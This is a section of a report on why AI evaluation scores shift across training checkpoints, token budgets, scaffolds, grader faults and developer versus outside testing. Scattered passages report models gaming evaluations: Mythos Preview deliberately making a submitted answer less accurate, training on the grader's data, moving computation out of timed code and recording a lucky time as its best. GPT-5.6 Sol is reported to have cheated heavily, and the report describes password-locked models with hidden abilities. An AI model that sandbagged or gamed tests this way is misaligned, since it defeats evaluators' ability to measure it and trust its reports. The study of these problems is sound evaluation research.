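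The ability to recover from mistakes helps more in some tasks than in others. In a practice network with no penalty for setting off alarms, a model can keep trying to get in. A competent defender might stop the attack after the first mistake.

### Checkpoints that get worse

More training doesn't improve everything. DeepSeek's record of training R1 is a useful example because it includes three intermediate checkpoints. Dev1 came from training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, Dev2 from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and Dev3 from further examples that included other kinds of writing. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning produced R1.

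| Test | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| ArenaHard (quality of replies to users) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

Between Dev2 and Dev3 the model got better at mathematics and programming but lost 5.5 points on the Chinese exam and 3.3 on factual questions. An outside tester who used Dev3 to estimate R1's abilities would have been almost exactly right about its mathematics but would have underestimated its programming by 283 rating points. A tester using Dev1 would have underestimated R1's mathematics by 21 points. A tester using R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained separately from the same base model, would have overestimated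 R1 on a Chinese mathematics contest, where R1-Zero scored 88.1 and R1 scored 78.8.

Some of these losses came from training the model to behave better. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read because it mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight fall in performance.

A model's behaviour can also change direction within a training run. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers but penalised long thinking. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again as its scores rose further. Two checkpoints from this run could therefore differ greatly in running cost and in performance under a tight token budget.

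Training can improve a model's results on a single try while worsening its results over many tries. After Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, it solved more AIME 2024 problems on the first try but fewer when it had 1,024 tries at each. On a planning task called BoxNet, both success rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning makes the model favour approaches that usually work and neglect rarer ones that some problems need. Across six benchmarks, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Cheng and colleagues tested mostly mathematics, programming and planning, so the same may not be true of hacking tasks. If it is, an attacker with a large budget might sometimes do better with the earlier checkpoint.

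### The curves that outsiders can check

Most of these scores come from developers, who choose which curves to publish. Meta presented smooth curves after describing large-scale reinforcement learning as "notoriously prone to instability", and readers can't tell how many runs went badly first. Microsoft AI, to its credit, showed its collapses, but each point on its mathematics and programming curves averages three neighbouring checkpoints, which hides some of the noise.

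Open checkpoints offer a way around this, since anyone can download them and run different tests. Two projects published theirs in autumn 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) accompanies two models, the larger with 70 billion parameters, with checkpoints from their post-training stages. Instella's average scores for its base model (76.7) and final reasoning model (73.2) are not directly comparable, because they come from different sets of tests.

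Even a very open project can omit the training step of its most important checkpoint. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) used a series of Olmo 3 checkpoints to study how reinforcement learning changes a model's reasoning. Ai2 had documented the training step of the intermediate checkpoints but not of the final, released one. The researchers knew only that it came after step 1,900, so they treated it as the last point without giving it a position on the training-step axis.

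It is also uncertain how far these results apply to a model like Mythos Preview. Leading companies' models are probably larger than most of these, and their reinforcement learning runs longer. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. Khatri and colleagues also left the training of agents, which matters most for hacking, to future work. Most published curves plot scores against training steps or computing power, while the claim about rapid gains after release is measured in weeks. Of the records here, only the one for Ai2's extension of Olmo 3 gives both a gain and the number of days it took.

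## Experiments in which the weights stay the same and the score changes

A model's score can rise a good deal without further training, because it also depends on how testers run the model. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a success rate as a joint result of the model, the tasks, the information the model sees, its environment, its scaffold and its budget. To measure the effect of one of these factors, testers keep the weights and everything else the same, change that factor and compare the scores.

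It is easy to change the model by accident when comparing test settings. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate in *Frontier Lag* how the losses from several poor settings multiply. If each of nine settings lets a model show 95% of its ability, the whole setup shows 63% (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). At 90% each, it shows only 39%. They also estimated such losses from published scores, but acknowledge that four of their comparisons involved a change of model. Those four figures therefore partly measure progress between models.

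### Early estimates

An early survey of such effects, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared improvements as different as web browsing and better prompts by converting them all into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train the original model. C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that does as well without the improvement as the original does with it. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and 55% once it can use a web browser. If a model without a browser would need five times as much computing power to train to reach 55%, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

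Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers had taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much computing power in training, so the improvement on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computing power more than 20 times. Most of the improvements in the survey were equivalent to an increase of more than 5 times, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

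These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. The figures also apply only to particular tests. For example, training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following but none on many other language tests. AISI says elicitation can match a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but that estimate probably comes from this survey and so isn't independent support for it.

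METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4, partly to help decide how large a safety margin should be. The 195 tasks included programming, research questions and repairing servers. With the same simple scaffold, the success rate rose from 5% for the raw pretrained model to 30% for the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained. METR then kept the June weights but added tools, rewrote the prompts, and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

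METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to add much ability to a model that its developer has already trained well for such work. METR may have overestimated the first gap, because its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and underestimated the second, because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR as showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version, but these figures support that only if OpenAI's post-training counts as elicitation.

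Testers have since begun to standardise these experiments. AISI published a protocol for them in July 2025, and NAAIMES, an international network of AI evaluation bodies, included them in its 2026 guidance for outside evaluators.

### Token budgets

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. Newer models can use far more. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described experiments that AISI ran with Irregular, an AI security company. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per task and used software that condensed the record of earlier work so that models could keep working. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

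Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from AISI's usual 2.5 million tokens to 50 million takes 4.3 doublings, and reaching 100 million takes 5.3. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. That adds up for a tester who needs hundreds of runs, but an attacker interested in one target could easily afford it.

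The token cap matters most for long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A low cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these largely determine a strong model's time horizon. One recent model's 80% horizon on cyber tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, the same change raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is especially uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes an expert only 12 hours.

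GPT-5.5 had an imperfect result on only one of the six longest tasks, and the cap seems to explain that too. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved that task every time.

On "The Last Ones", a tenfold increase in the token budget and a change of model each added about six steps to the average score. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. In AISI's April tests, which allowed up to 100 million, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the earlier Mythos checkpoint averaged 22.

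Gains outside hacking vary more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, tested six models on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold, five runs per task and budgets well above the usual ones. Raising the budget from the usual level to the largest added about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. It added at most 1.3 points on two software benchmarks and almost nothing on HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

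Token budgets matter in software too, even though the gains there were small. The usual budgets already ran to several million tokens, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million raised software scores by about 25%. The starting budget is as important as the final one in interpreting any such figure.

Extra tokens can also stop helping. On "The Last Ones", McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos checkpoint's average number of steps had almost levelled off by 100 million tokens, at a high but imperfect score. Anthropic reports in its system card that the early snapshot was still improving at its token limit. If both are right, a larger budget would narrow the gap between the two checkpoints.

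### Scaffolds, tools and prompts

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which a model works by typing commands into a computer. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on it with two scaffolds. The model scored about 20 percentage points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard one. Many readers would attribute a gap that large to a difference between two models.

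But when Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit to 32 times the original, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 was mainly slower, so the model had often run out of time on tasks it could have solved. Changing the scaffold can easily change the effective budget too.

Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup on Anthropic's code-optimisation test with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with the experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours, so the same weights fell just short of the eight-hour mark with one scaffold and went well past the 40-hour mark with the other. Opus 4.5 had reached a 252-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, so someone who saw only the standard results might have concluded that Opus 4.6 was worse at this task than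 its predecessor.

Scaffolds can also lower a model's score. METR found that GPT-4 did noticeably worse in two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, than in METR's own very simple one. METR warned that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily reduce a score by accident.

Changing only the prompt once made a large difference to scores. Davidson and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step improved results on many benchmarks as much as using more than nine times the training compute would, at about ten times the running cost. Developers have since trained many models to do this without being asked, often with a setting that turns it on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor examined the full text of papers on such models and found that only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on.

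### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but testers still count it as elicitation when a small amount of extra training brings out an ability the model already had. This is often hard to distinguish from teaching the model something new.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) studied models with deliberately hidden abilities, so the researchers knew the abilities were there. Some of the models would use an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Better prompts recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task.

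This experiment tests the elicitation methods themselves, which ordinary experiments can't do. If a tester in an ordinary experiment improves the prompts for a week and the score stays flat, the model may have reached its limit, or prompting may be the wrong method. But ordinary models may not hide abilities the way these models did, so the result can't show how often prompting misses an ability in practice.

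Models sometimes perform below their ability in tests. An early version of Mythos Preview obtained an exact answer by a forbidden method, then reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate.

### Number of attempts

Testers can let a model submit several answers within one run, or start several runs and count a success if any run succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues measured both. In the second column below, the total budget stays the same, so each of ten runs gets a tenth of the tokens.

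| Gain in percentage points | Several answers in one run | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (software) | 10.4 | 6.3 |

Fresh starts helped most on questions a model can answer without a long series of actions. On the mathematics and software tasks, a short run often ended before the model had made enough progress. Newer models generally gained less from fresh starts, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did slightly worse with ten short runs, although that set had only 12 problems.

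*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggests that, past some point, tokens are better used on several new attempts than on making one attempt longer. Among eleven independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of ten beats the eleventh at odds of ten to one. Those odds equal 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so taking the best of several independent attempts gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 tokens to 100 million, but by the end of that range their gains across all the benchmarks together had fallen below 400 points per tenfold increase.

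Users wouldn't get all of these gains. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. So resubmitting is likely to help a hacker, who can usually see whether an attack has worked, more than a patient, who can't check which of ten diagnoses is right.

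The best score from many attempts also depends partly on luck. While speeding up a program for an Anthropic employee, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which reran identical code. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes listed a stable median of about 7.58. Anthropic's code-optimisation results are also best scores, so part of a difference between two models could come from the number of attempts.

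### Faults in the tests

All of these experiments assume that the test works as intended. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic admitted finding oversights late in its evaluations that "had put us at risk of underestimating model capabilities".

A bug in Anthropic's AI research tests limited models to a context window of 200,000 tokens, although some of them can handle a million. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, so the limit could make a model lose track of its earlier work on a long task. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and updated the model's scores. It says the changes did not affect its earlier conclusions.

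The grader in Anthropic's version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had also marked some correct answers as wrong. Anthropic corrected the results and warned that they might not match those it had published earlier. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges on every attempt. Comparing this with an older model's original score would overstate the improvement, because part of the difference would come from the correction.

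Faults can also raise scores. In one test, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained a forecasting model on it. In another, it moved the main computation outside the timed section of the program. Anthropic excluded attempts with such problems and had people check the best results.

Public benchmarks have similar problems. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, even though people and AI models had reviewed them before release. The team ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both the original and repaired versions. Some scores moved by as much as 12 percentage points, but the overall ranking stayed much the same.

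The repairs mostly helped stronger models. On five tasks, success rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%, largely because the old grader had rejected valid solutions. The two weakest combinations lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and a weak model gains little when a grader starts accepting solutions that the model rarely finds. If testers repair a benchmark between tests of two checkpoints, the change in scores can look much like a real gain in ability on hard tasks.

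### Separating a better checkpoint from a better test

To separate the two, testers can run both checkpoints on one frozen setup, with the same tasks, scaffold, prompts, budget and grader, and then run both again on the best setup they have. Here is an invented example:

| Success rate | Frozen setup | Best current setup |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 30% | 45% |
| New checkpoint | 40% | 65% |

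Suppose the tester had published 30% for the old checkpoint in April and 65% for the new one in May, so that readers saw a gain of 35 points. If the checkpoints are compared on the frozen setup, the new weights account for 10 of those points and the better setup adds the other 25. If they are compared on the best setup, the new weights account for 20, and the other 15 are what the better setup adds to the old checkpoint's score.

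Both ways of dividing up the 35 points are correct. They differ because the new checkpoint makes better use of the better setup. The frozen comparison is more useful for continuing a series of older results, while the best setup is a better measure of what a determined user could do now. The effect of training can also change direction between setups. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a model solved more problems after training than before when given one try, but fewer when given 1,024.

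The table also needs a lot of data. With 100 independent attempts in each cell, the standard error of the gain between checkpoints is about 7 points, so the 20-point gain is fairly clear but the 10-point gain could be luck. The difference between the two gains has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so 100 attempts per cell are too few to show that the new checkpoint benefits more from the better setup.

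AISI's time horizons allow a similar calculation with real figures, although they compare different models and not two checkpoints of one model. The recent model's horizon was 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, and the strongest models' was 14 hours with 50 million, 21 times as long. With 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models' horizon was 2 hours, only 3 times as long as the recent model's. The larger budget accounts for the remaining factor of 7. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a 21-fold increase looks like almost 21 months of progress, and a threefold increase looks like about seven and a half. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched budgets, across a wide range of budgets.

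In Anthropic's code-optimisation results, Opus 4.6 reached a speedup of 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Mythos Preview reached 399 times with the standard scaffold, about twice Opus 4.6's speedup with the same scaffold but slightly less than Opus 4.6's with the experimental one. Anthropic's table has no result for Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold, so readers can't tell whether Mythos Preview would have gained as much from it.

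To keep a setup frozen, testers have to save copies of everything a task depends on. Twelve of the faulty Terminal-Bench tasks broke after release because outside software or websites changed. The frozen tasks also have to remain hard enough. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest self-contained cyber tasks every time, even with 2.5 million tokens, so a better checkpoint could show no gain on them. On the best setup, testers should put as much work into prompts and tools for the old checkpoint as for the new one, or the comparison will favour whichever model they tuned the scaffold for.

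AISI could rerun the earlier checkpoint alongside the newer one to check whether changes in its own setup contributed to Mythos Preview's gain, but only if Anthropic still made the earlier checkpoint available.

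## Developers' results and outsiders' results compared

A developer and an outside tester can publish different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake. In the best-known case, OpenAI's o3, the outside tester's score was lower.

### How o3's score fell from 25% to 10%

When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it announced a FrontierMath score of just over 25% (Fortune, 2025). Earlier models, including GPT-4, had scored less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the released model and got about 10%. It published the result on 18 April, according to *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025).

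Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap between the two results. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, allowed more computing power, or used an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch AI used.

The choice of problems probably explains little by itself. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If nearly all of those 180 problems were also in the larger set, a model that solved the same 45 and failed every new problem would still have scored about 15%.

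Computing power could explain more of the gap. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out of tokens, so o3 presumably had about 100,000 per problem in April. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said at the demonstration that the company got over 25% with aggressive settings for computing power.

OpenAI's o3 also changed between its December preview and its release. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested both versions and published the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with more, while the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed that these were different models and that the product offered less computing power than the preview had used. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI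 said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general, Candid.Technology reported.

The puzzle scores probably exaggerate the loss of general ability, because OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but didn't train the released model on it directly. ARC Prize also couldn't get a usable score for the released model's high setting, which returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but the puzzles it finished first tended to be easier. Its score on all 100 could range from about 30%, if every missing answer were wrong, to about 93%, if every one were right.

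OpenAI's 25% may well have been accurate for the system it tested, but customers never got that system. The o3 they got scored much lower, although people often assume that a model can only improve between a demonstration and a release.

Epoch AI's test was also less independent of OpenAI than it looked. OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and that many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about it. This does not show that OpenAI's score was inflated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Neither of the old o3 scores is comparable with scores on the new version.

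### Other pairs

OpenAI and Epoch AI used versions of the same benchmark. More often, developers and outsiders run different tests, so readers can compare their conclusions but not their scores.

METR and OpenAI both found a mild improvement in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, a little longer than GPT-5's, with an interval from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. OpenAI's finding came from its own benchmark scores, which it shared with METR. METR used those scores to check its own result, so the two findings weren't fully independent.

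METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without safeguards. The model cheated so often that METR's time-horizon estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR trusted none of these numbers, and it based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals largely on OpenAI's scores and the long-term trend.

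| Model and outside tester | Measured first | Published first | Higher result | Same version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Epoch AI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | Probably OpenAI | Both in November 2025 | About the same | Apparently |
| Mythos Preview, AISI's first tests | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic | Different tests | No |
| Mythos Preview, AISI's second tests | Anthropic | Anthropic | Different tests | Probably |
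| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Probably OpenAI | Unclear | Too uncertain to say | Yes |

In all five cases, the developer probably measured first. Only for o3 did the developer and an outsider use the same benchmark, and the developer got the higher score. None of the cases shows an outsider scoring higher than the developer with the same version on the same test. But five cases are far too few to show how often that happens, and they include only those where someone published enough detail to allow a comparison.

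Some apparent comparisons between a developer's result and an outsider's contain only one measurement. SecureBio wrote a test of practical virology with images, but Anthropic ran it for the Mythos Preview system card. Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, compared with 48.3% for Opus 4.6 and 22.1% for human experts. An outside group chose the questions, which makes the result somewhat more independent, but nobody outside Anthropic checked how the company ran the test.

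SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Publishing both sets of scores next to OpenAI's would show how much the model changed between checkpoints and how much SecureBio's results differed from OpenAI's.

### Why outsiders might find more

Outside testers have specialist tests that a developer would struggle to build. Mythos Preview had already solved all of Anthropic's Cybench challenges, but AISI's cyber ranges were still hard enough to be informative.

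Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies, has given a sequence-design problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market since 2018. Anthropic would have needed years to collect that comparison group on its own. The data are unpublished, so models can't have learned the answers in training. Anthropic had each model try the problem eight times, and Dyno graded the results. Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of the human participants' scores, but below the best.

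Outsiders may also give a model a larger token budget than its developer does. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget up to then, although tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. An outsider's budget can also be smaller than the developer's, as Epoch AI's early limit on FrontierMath was.

Outside testers' methods can get better results from a model even when its developer knows it better. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and estimated a time horizon of under an hour, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's scaffold. The comparison was preliminary, and the two sets of tasks weren't identical. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different style of work. GPT-5.4 did much better with Codex on Terminal-Bench, so neither the developer's scaffold nor the outsider's is reliably better.

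#### The best of several teams

Even without better tests, budgets or methods, outsiders have an advantage in numbers. Suppose that several equally skilled teams test the same checkpoint and that their results scatter around a shared average in a bell curve. With n teams, the best result is expected to exceed the average by this many standard deviations:

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of results below x. A team with result x comes first if the other n − 1 teams all score below x, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n teams could come first. The formula gives 0.56 standard deviations above the average for two teams, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. If the average score is 50% and the standard deviation is 5 points, the best of five teams should get about 56% and the best of ten about 58%.

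If the developer is added as a sixth team with the same skill, it has a one-in-six chance of getting the highest score, so at least one of the five outsiders will beat it 83% of the time. With ten outsiders, the figure is 91%. Newspapers could repeatedly and accurately report that outsiders had found more than the developer, even though no outsider was better at testing.

Whether the extra points are real ability depends on why the teams differ. If one team found a better prompt, other people can use it too, and the checkpoint can do more than the developer reported. If the team was lucky in a small number of attempts, its lead will disappear when it repeats the test. If luck accounts for half the variance, the best of five teams should keep about 3 of its 6 points on a repeat.

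Teams that share tasks and methods get more similar results than independent teams do. The best of five independent teams is expected to score 1.16 standard deviations above the average, but this lead falls to 0.82 if the teams' results have a correlation of 0.5. Developers can also pick the best of several results, as Anthropic does when it reports the highest biology score from several model snapshots.

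The advantage grows if people can combine what different teams achieved. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a mathematics competition Epoch AI held on a small part of FrontierMath, in which the average human team solved 19% of the problems but the teams together solved 35%. METR similarly credited an imaginary "composite" agent with the best result any model had achieved on each task. Its time horizon was about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warned that this method picks out whichever agent was luckiest on each task, and doubted that anyone could build an agent nearly that good if it had only one try at each.

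#### Selective publication

Selective publication can produce the same pattern even if the model has no hidden ability. Suppose the developer reports the true average, teams' scores differ only by luck, and a team publishes only if its score beats the developer's. The published scores will then average 0.8 standard deviations above the true average. If teams publish only when they score more than one standard deviation above it, about one team in six will publish. Their scores will average 1.5 standard deviations too high, which is almost exactly the excess expected from the best of ten honest teams.

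A reader who sees only the published scores can't tell these explanations apart. It would help to know how many teams tested the model and whether they had promised in advance to publish. Epoch AI says it publishes all results regardless of performance. xAI paid it to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement. Its o3 result is also evidence that outsiders do publish scores lower than the developer's.

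### Why outsiders might find less, or find it later

An outsider's result depends heavily on the access the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into the model itself, information about it, and time, and proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit |
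|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: testers also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: testers can inspect the model's internal activity and fine-tune it | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

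Testing arrangements don't always fit one level. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's interface and had no reported access to the model's internals, which would put the test at AL1. But OpenAI also provided the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex, and answers to a questionnaire about risks, which is more like AL2. Reporting the three parts separately is therefore more useful than giving the whole test one level.

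Poor access mostly leads testers to underestimate a model. If they can use only the public product, its safeguards may hide what it can do, and limits on requests may leave them with too few attempts. A developer could remove much of this problem without revealing the weights, because black-box access can include a helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and information can also prevent overestimates, because testers can rerun tests that gave surprising results and look for mistakes in their own setup.

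Which version outsiders test matters as much as the type of access they get. AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch, and its first tests of Mythos Preview also used an early snapshot. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model after the developer has replaced it, so that others can repeat the test.

Outside testers usually have little time. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. It had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, receiving a first checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and delivering preliminary findings ten days later. SecureBio had eight days to test two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. The most generous level on Charnock and colleagues' scale is more than 20 business days.

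#### Permission to publish

Some outside testers need the developer's approval before they can publish their results. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the reports. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and didn't change any conclusions because of the review. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

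METR takes no payment for this work, but it usually needs the developer's cooperation. It partnered with the developer on 12 of the 15 model reports in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The other three covered DeepSeek and Alibaba Qwen models, whose weights anyone could download.

The terms for outside testing have improved somewhat. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for allowing more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

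#### How far behind academic tests are

Academic researchers are outsiders too, and there are far more of them than professional evaluators. They often test models that are well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the model tested in the median paper was 10.45 ECI points below the strongest public model at the time of the test, and that this gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

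On the ARC-AGI curve given earlier, if the strongest model scores 72%, a model 10.45 points behind it scores about 23%. A doctor or lawyer who reads such a paper could get a badly outdated idea of what AI can do, especially since Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

The size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave one. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, enough to lower the ARC-AGI score from 72% to about 56%. Perhaps researchers who report dates also choose newer models, or the estimated dates are too late, which would make the other papers look further behind than they were. Both figures compare models at the time of testing, so the wait for publication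 adds to the delay. They come from papers on subjects such as medicine and law, and are weak evidence of how far behind AISI or METR might be.

### What developers expected

A developer may know about a gain for weeks before telling anyone, yet people often rely on what developers had published to judge whether outsiders notice gains before developers expect them.

Early signs in Mythos Preview's training led Anthropic to hold its 24-hour review. Those signs came before METR tested the model in March, so Anthropic seems to have expected a very capable model before METR measured one. The public heard about the model only in April.

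Anthropic described those early signs after it knew the results, and hindsight may have made its expectations look firmer than they were. The review is better evidence of what Anthropic expected, because it took place before the outside results and the company had never held one before. A company would be unlikely to delay its own staff's access to a model it expected to be ordinary. Even if Anthropic expected a strong model, though, it may not have predicted specific results on AISI's ranges, such as the completion of a 32-step attack.

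Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview was above the trend for its earlier models. Using its own version of the ECI, it estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it split the trend line. After interviewing the researchers involved, Anthropic traced the identifiable gains to specific advances made by people. Some staff must have known about these advances before any test, so the jump may not have surprised the company. Anthropic didn't publish the details, so outsiders who relied on the trend could not have predicted the jump.

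Staff can also overestimate a model's work. In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

OpenAI has come closest to stating its expectations on record to an outside evaluator. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that the abilities METR had measured fitted the trend in training compute, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. This counts against the idea that METR had found something OpenAI didn't expect. But the assurances refer to results METR already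 had, so they were not a forecast, and METR did not verify them independently.

Outsiders have more clearly challenged how developers interpret their evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI doing AI research. METR argued that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions.

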